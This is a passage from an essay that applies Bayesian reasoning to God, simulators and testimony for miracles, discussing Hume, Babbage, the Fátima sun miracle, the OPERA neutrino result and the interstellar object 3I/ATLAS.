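Simulators do differ from God in their origin. Bostrom stresses that they would be subject to the laws of their own world, and adds that they might well be finite and that God might have made them. If you doubt that a mind can exist without parts, you have a reason to find simulators more probable than the God of traditional theology. But simulators explain less, because they need a world of their own with laws that permit life and computers. If fine-tuning in our universe is puzzling, it will probably be puzzling in theirs too. Someone who objects that God is an unexplained explanation has to make the same objection to the simulators' universe.

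According to *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, Chalmers says that a simulator wouldn't be a god because it wouldn't be worthy of worship. That may be a good reason not to call the simulator a god, but it doesn't affect how likely it is to exist.

A maker's goodness, on the other hand, does affect the evidence. Schwitzgebel argues that a simulator would be responsible for the plague and the Holocaust, and so couldn't be good. Chalmers replies that this is the old problem of evil, which arises for any creator, and suspects that any creator we have is morally imperfect. Suffering counts against a perfectly good God much more than against a careless or cruel simulator. Some philosophers defend God by suggesting that earthquakes and diseases may be the free choices of whoever runs our simulation, and that the world God made has neither. This defence makes theism fit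 the facts better, but it lowers theism's prior probability because it requires simulators as well as God.

Lack of detail favours the simulation hypothesis only when it is compared with particular religious creeds. The claim that our descendants, or people like them, are running a computer model of their own history is much more specific than the claim that some intelligence made our world.

The argument from known technology is the best reason for treating simulators differently. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Philo objected that nobody has watched the making of a universe. But people have watched programmers make small simulated worlds and can see these worlds improving. Bostrom notes that one could make an argument of the same form about civilisations that create new universes by physical means. He thinks we would learn less from it, partly because it wouldn't surprise us if no civilisation could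 ever do this. Theists have no comparable record showing that a mind could make a world by willing it. However, no programmer has yet shown that a simulated person would be conscious, and if Birch is right, we can infer little about anybody else's computers from what we know about our own.

A person can therefore reasonably think simulators somewhat more probable than God, but she can't dismiss the idea of a maker as absurd, because simulators would be makers. If she gives the simulation hypothesis a 20% chance, she has to give at least a 20% chance to the claim that some intelligence made our world. She may still put the God of a particular religion at one in a million, if she thinks that basic minds are very unlikely and that suffering counts heavily against a good one. A believer who mocks simulators is similarly inconsistent, since he already thinks that someone outside nature made the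 world, watches it and could intervene in it.

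## Testimony for miracles and anomalous results in science

Nobody says they have seen another universe, but most religions have stories about people who saw astonishing events. We rely on witnesses for much of what we believe about crimes, battles and distant countries. A believer can fairly ask why we should stop trusting witnesses when they describe a miracle.

### Hume's maxim

Hume thought of his argument against miracles as a young man in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a recent miracle in his convent. According to the life of Hume on Electric Scotland, the Jesuit was at a loss at first, but then objected that the argument had to be wrong because it would count just as much against the miracles in the Gospels. Hume said that he "thought proper to admit" this as a sufficient answer. He published the argument in 1748 in the essay "Of Miracles".

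Hume argues that we trust witnesses only because experience shows that they usually get things right. Testimony is therefore one kind of evidence from experience, and we must weigh it against the rest. He defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature by a god or some other invisible agent, and we only call something a law of nature if all our experience supports it. So the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. Testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. When someone tells Hume that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is less likely that the man rose or that the speaker is lying or mistaken, and he rejects the less likely option.

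William Paley took Hume to mean that miracles can't happen because laws of nature have no exceptions, which would assume what Hume had to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* answers that Hume's conclusion is about what we should believe, not what is possible. Hume imagines writers in every language agreeing that the whole earth went dark for eight days in 1600, and says we should then accept that it did, though he would look for a natural cause. In a letter he wrote that good testimony to a 48-hour absence of the sun would only show that "the machine of the globe was disordered".

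Hume was stricter about religion. If all the historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her tomb and then ruled for three more years, he would suspect a trick. If people used the story to found a new religion, he would reject it without examining it, because so many stories of that kind have fooled people. Bayes's rule justifies part of this. If people invent religious wonders more often than other wonders, a report of a religious wonder has a smaller Bayes factor. That justifies giving the report less weight, but not rejecting it unexamined. In Hume's *Dialogues*, Cleanthes complains about sceptics who reject theology without looking at the evidence, and his complaint applies to Hume too.

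The biographer on Electric Scotland objects that we can't infer from our experience of the ordinary course of nature what God might do on a special occasion, for a moral purpose. This is true, but our experience also includes the occasions when people hoped for a miracle and didn't get one. Even someone who is sure that God exists should therefore give any particular miracle a low prior probability, as Christians do when they hear about the miracles of other religions.

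### Counting witnesses

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, answered Hume with a calculation in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837). He estimated that 200 billion people had died and assumed, for the sake of argument, that none had come back, which made the odds against a resurrection 200 billion to 1. He then supposed that six witnesses, each wrong once in a hundred times, independently say that a man rose from the dead. The chance that all six are wrong is one in a trillion, a fifth of the probability of the miracle. Bayes's rule gives almost the same answer. Each witness's testimony has a Bayes factor of 99, so the six together have a factor of about 940 billion, which makes the odds nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the resurrection.

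John Earman, a philosopher of physics with no sympathy for Christian doctrine, made the same point in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). He thought Hume's maxim was a truism, because it only says that we should believe in a miracle when the evidence makes it more likely than not. If the miracle's prior probability isn't zero, and each witness is more likely to report it if it happened than if it didn't, enough independent witnesses can make it more likely than not, however small the prior.

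Suppose the prior odds of a miracle are 1 to a billion, and the testimony of each of ten independent witnesses has a Bayes factor of 10. The combined Bayes factor is 10 billion, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favour. If nine of the witnesses are only repeating what the tenth told them, they count as one witness, and the odds are still 1 to 100 million.

Most real groups of witnesses are only partly independent. They have different eyes and memories, but a rumour or a trick could still mislead them all at once, as when a magician fools a whole theatre. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this would happen if there had been no miracle. Their combined Bayes factor then can't be more than 10,000, so their testimony can't raise odds of 1 to a billion above 1 to 100,000, however many witnesses there are.

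Believers who use Babbage's arithmetic to defend their own miracles also have to apply it to other people's. Hume pointed out that many people had testified to cures at the tomb of the Abbé Pâris, a French clergyman, and that some had done so before respected judges in Paris. The Jesuits, who opposed the Abbé's followers, did not accept the cures as miracles.

### The sun at Fátima

One reported modern miracle has far more witnesses than Babbage asked for. In 1917 three children in the Portuguese village of Fátima said that the Virgin Mary was appearing to them on the 13th of each month and would perform a great miracle in October. About 70,000 people came to see it. It rained all morning, but soon after noon the rain stopped, the clouds opened and somebody shouted to the crowd to look at the sun. People said that it had become a pale disc they could look at without pain, and that it spun,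 threw off sparks like a firework wheel, coloured everything around them and seemed to plunge towards the earth three times. They said it returned to normal after about ten minutes, and many reported that their soaked clothes were dry.

Scott Alexander's *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reviews the evidence in some 30,000 words. About 150 eyewitness accounts survive, and Alexander traced sixty to reliable sources. Sixteen witnesses gave sworn statements to a parish inquiry that began about a week later. The witnesses included lawyers, a mathematics professor and a reporter from an anti-Catholic newspaper, who wrote that the sun "danced". Only two people clearly said they saw nothing unusual, and about three more may have meant the same. Alexander guesses that 90% to 95% of the crowd saw something.

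The accounts agree less well on the details. Most mention only some of the main events, and people disagreed about which colours they saw and in what order. The mathematics professor's careful, numbered list of observations omits the sun's fall, which other people had taken for the end of the world. One pilgrim saw the crowd turn red and then gold but didn't see the sun spin. A few people also reported seeing figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* quotes accounts of St Joseph inside the disc and of the Virgin's smiling face in front of it.

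These witnesses weren't independent in Babbage's sense. They had come expecting a miracle, looked up because other people were shouting, and talked about it afterwards. Some gave their accounts decades later. The commentator Richard Hanania criticises Alexander for being too impressed by the size of the crowd. Sixty accounts make it almost certain that thousands of people had a strange experience, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused it, since whatever fooled one person could have fooled the rest.

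The real sun can't have moved, or people all over the world would have noticed. Defenders of the miracle therefore say either that God gave the crowd a vision or that he put something else in the sky. The priest and philosopher Philippe Dalleur favoured a bright object south of the village. He found that the shadows in a photograph of the crowd pointed to a light about 30 degrees above the horizon, whereas the sun was at about 42 degrees. Alexander calculated that such an object would have been about two miles up and 200 feet wide.

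### Muse's defence

Ethan Muse, a Catholic who defends the miracle on his blog Motiva Credibilitatis, thinks that Dalleur was right and that illusions can't explain the evidence. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Witnesses could look at the disc comfortably, which would require something to dim the midday sun about 100,000 times.
2. Cloud thick enough to do that would be obvious, yet the witnesses who described the clouds said that they were patchy or had parted.
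3. People who stare at the sun see colours and movement because its brightness overwhelms their eyes. If the sun was dim enough to be comfortable, it was too dim to cause illusions.
4. People miles away, who weren't part of the crowd, saw it too.
5. Clothes that are soaked through take hours to dry in cool, damp air, and these dried in minutes.

Alexander's first explanation was an unknown optical illusion that happens more easily when thin cloud half covers the sun and people expect to see something. He admitted that this was a "very tenuous, skeletal draft". Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle* describes how he went to look for himself in 2026 at Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia where pilgrims often report that the sun spins. One evening his wife suddenly said that the sun had stopped being bright and turned into a disc that was pulsing and changing colour. Alexander, sitting next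 to her, saw only some odd afterimages. The effect stopped after about thirty seconds. Her eyes were streaming, and she had a white spot in the middle of her vision for a few minutes. A week or two after they got home to California, it happened to her again under similar clouds.

Alexander now thinks that bright clouds around the sun make it look dimmer than it is, so people keep looking. The sun's afterimage then overlaps the sun itself and changes colour as the eye recovers. Small eye movements spread the afterimage into a shimmering rim. Longer staring may tint everything the person sees, which would explain why the crowd looked purple and yellow.

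The experience of Alexander's wife is good evidence against Muse's third step. The sun seemed comfortably dim to her while it was bright enough to make her eyes water and leave a spot. Doctors have also described pilgrims with eye injuries that lasted for weeks or months, and two of them had seen the sun change colour. But she didn't see it spin, and Alexander admits that he has no good explanation of the spinning. He also hasn't fully answered the first two steps. The thin layer of moisture he suggests would let through about 5% of the sun's light, but by Muse's figures it would have to let through 0.001%. Thicker cloud could dim the sun enough, since many people have seen it as a pale disc through cloud, but then most of the witnesses were wrong about how clear the sky was.

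The distant witnesses are less independent than they seem. The best evidence comes from Alburitel, a village about ten miles away, where Muse says two separate groups saw the sun fall. But the villagers expected something in the sky and had blackened pieces of glass with candle smoke to look through. The main witnesses from the two groups were brothers who both became priests, and one of them was in charge of the shrine at Fátima when he told his story, about forty years later. Alexander estimates that 150,000 other people in the area could have seen a bright object, yet only a handful said they did. Muse replies that far fewer had a clear view in that weather, and that hardly anyone asked them.

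Muse has also found reports from two beaches, 120 and 160 kilometres away, where nobody would have expected a miracle. These don't fit his theory. From 160 kilometres, an object two miles up would barely clear the horizon, and if it was 200 feet wide it would look about a twenty-fourth as wide as the sun, so nobody would mistake it for the sun. The reports make more sense if a few people on the coast happened to stare at the real sun through the right kind of cloud.

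The photograph is hard to judge. Mark Grant, a doctoral student in mathematics, simulated the scene and found that Dalleur's method gave the correct height for the sun in a clear sky but was 15 to 20 degrees out when there were very bright clouds, which is more than the 12 degrees the argument depends on. Dalleur replied that Grant's clouds had blurred away the sharp shadows seen in the real photograph, and that about a dozen of those shadows point to the same place. An expert with no stake in the outcome could probably make progress on this dispute.

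The dry clothes remain the worst problem for Alexander. He suggests that shocked people remember things that didn't happen, as witnesses to crimes do. This is plausible, but it could explain away almost anything. The clothes are also a problem for Dalleur's object, which should have set fire to the village underneath it if it was hot enough to dry a crowd three miles away.

### Other crowds

The most useful thing Alexander did was to look for similar reports elsewhere.

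| Place and year | Crowd | What people said about the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ghiaie, Italy, 1944 | 200,000 or more | It spun and sent out coloured beams |
| Heroldsbach, Germany, 1949 | 10,000 | It spun, changed colour and rushed towards them |
| Necedah, Wisconsin, 1950 | 50,000 or more | Some saw it spin towards the earth, but journalists saw nothing unusual |
| Lubbock, Texas, 1988 | 10,000 | 186 of the 247 people who gave statements saw it spin |
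| Benin City, Nigeria, 2017 | 30,000 | It moved backwards and forwards and gave off blue and gold light |

The Catholic Church condemned the visions at Heroldsbach and Necedah as false. Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* describes something similar in a Buddhist setting. At Fátima, people reported strange lights on 13 August, before the great miracle, and kept reporting them until at least 1925. Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who had been in the crowd, wrote that he later looked at the sun half hidden by clouds and saw the same colours and rotation. Muse thinks Coelho exaggerated for political reasons, and cites another witness who saw both kinds of display and said they were quite different.

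These reports show that crowds see the sun spin when, even by the Church's account, there is no miracle. McNabb and Blado argue in *Mary and Fatima* (2020) that an event like Fátima is more likely if Catholicism is true than if it isn't, and so makes Catholicism more probable. It may, but only slightly if the same thing happens at false apparitions and Buddhist temples. Muse can say that God also sent smaller signs to other places, or designed each miracle differently, but if he can add such explanations, his theory would fit almost any pattern of reports.

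Many Christians are unconvinced as well. Dustin Crummett, who opposed Muse in the debate reviewed in Bentham's Bulldog's *A Clash of Titans*, is an Anglican philosopher. Even Adelstein, who writes the Bentham's Bulldog blog, says in *Are The Fatima Children Unprecedented?* that the case for a miracle seems to crumble the more one looks at it.

Alexander also asks how far an unexplained miracle should move an atheist. Suppose she gives a God who works miracles a probability of 1%, and thinks the evidence from Fátima is nine times as likely if such a God exists. Her probability rises to about 8%, and two more equally impressive miracles would raise it to 88%. Hardly any atheist would change her mind like this. Alexander's explanation is that if people can easily produce convincing false miracles, the second and third add almost nothing. If she thinks there is an even chance that such stories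 arise just as often without God, the three miracles together only raise her probability from 1% to about 2%.

He warns against circular reasoning. Someone who is sure there is no God might dismiss all miracle reports as false for that reason, and then use their falsity to lower her already low prior for God's existence.

### Neutrinos faster than light

Physicists also disbelieve strong evidence for very improbable things. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy about 60 billionths of a second faster than light would have. The result, based on about 16,000 neutrinos, was six standard deviations from the speed of light, a gap that would arise by chance about once in a billion times. If physicists had treated that as a Bayes factor of a billion against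 relativity, nearly all of them should have given up on the theory.

Very few physicists believed the OPERA experiment's 2011 report that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Relativity had passed a century of tests. In 1987 astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away within hours of its light, and at OPERA's speed they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the observation made the claim harder to believe but didn't refute it. The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for a mistake.

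The six standard deviations allowed for chance and for the errors the team knew about, but not for errors nobody had thought of. If there was a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden fault, the Bayes factor couldn't be much more than 100, however many neutrinos the team timed. In the autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos and got the same answer, which ruled out one possible mistake. But both measurements relied on the same timing equipment, so they were no more independent than witnesses who had all heard the story from one person.

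Early in 2012 the OPERA team found that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed the signal from a satellite clock, and that another clock was running slightly fast. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos and found that they travelled at about the speed of light. OPERA's corrected measurements gave the same result. Because ICARUS used different equipment, its seven neutrinos were better evidence than the 16,000 that OPERA had first timed.

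For five months, physicists rejected a careful report by capable people that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, without knowing what was wrong with it. Someone who doubts the miracle reported at Fátima but can't explain it is doing the same, and that alone isn't a double standard. A believer who asks "then how do you explain it?" should consider whether he would have believed in faster-than-light neutrinos in December 2011.

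### A comet or a spacecraft

In July 2025 a telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object from outside the solar system that astronomers have seen passing through it. Within weeks Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, suggested that it might be alien technology. With two colleagues he pointed out that its path lay within five degrees of the plane in which the planets move. The probability of this is about 1 in 500 for an object coming from a random direction. It would also pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. At first it looked about 20 kilometres wide, which seemed much too big for an object arriving by chance. All three said it was most likely a natural object, probably a comet.

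Most astronomers thought so too, and some were annoyed that Loeb was getting so much attention, but they still checked. Images from the Hubble Space Telescope showed that most of the light came from a cloud of dust, and that the solid part was at most about 5.6 kilometres wide. The James Webb Space Telescope found carbon dioxide and water vapour coming off it, as expected from a comet, though the share of carbon dioxide was unusually large. Radio astronomers listened for artificial signals and found none. In November NASA said it was a comet.

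Loeb's figure of 1 in 500 is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose that feature after seeing the object's path. Anyone who checks a hundred independent features of an ordinary comet has an 18% chance of finding at least one this unusual. Even if aliens were certain to choose this path, the Bayes factor would be only 500. For someone who started at one in a million, that would raise the probability of alien origin to 1 in 2,000, and the dust and gas would then lower it again.

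Loeb himself complained about selective scepticism in *Extraterrestrial* (2021), a book about an earlier interstellar visitor. He objected that physicists respect work on extra dimensions and the multiverse, for which they have no evidence, but ridicule the search for alien technology. He is partly right, because astronomers can observe a suspected spacecraft through a telescope but cannot observe another universe. That is a good reason to look for alien technology, but not to believe that a particular comet is an example of it.

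### Repeating an observation and tracing a mistake

Scientists have sometimes discounted witnesses unfairly. In the eighteenth century, many dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasants' tales. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. People in separate villages gave him consistent accounts of what they had seen and heard, and the stones he collected resembled one another but not the local rock. After his report, hardly any scientist doubted that stones fall from the sky.

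Biot's witnesses were nearly independent, and he also had physical evidence. A miracle could have evidence of this kind. If doctors in several hospitals had X-rays of a patient with a missing leg and later of the same patient with two legs, a sceptic could no longer blame shared expectations. She would have to suppose a large, well-organised fraud, and at some point that would be harder to believe than the restoration of the leg.

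OPERA's critics also had the advantage that physicists could repeat the experiment, changing one part at a time and checking the result with a different detector. People have only begun to test reports of a spinning sun this way. Alexander's wife has seen something like it twice, under similar clouds, and he has asked for surveys of pilgrims and attempts to film it. Researchers could compare what people see under different skies, or when nobody has told them what to expect, without asking anyone to stare at the sun. Fátima would be much less mysterious if the effect turned up as often among people who expected nothing, in places with no apparitions.

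Nobody can do this with an event that happened once, long ago, and left nothing to examine. If the witnesses are dead and their accounts depend on one another, historians can't find the mistake even if there is one. This doesn't show that the event never happened, and it applies to ordinary history as well as to miracles. But an ordinary event may start at odds of 1 to 10, which a couple of decent witnesses can overcome, whereas a resurrection starts at something like Babbage's 1 to 200 billion. Believers can argue that God had a reason to perform this particular miracle and that this makes the odds much better. They then have to say how often God does such things, which is difficult if he usually stays hidden. The blog Ontalogia similarly argues that Muse has to reconcile his views on miracles and God's hiddenness before anyone can settle the historical question.
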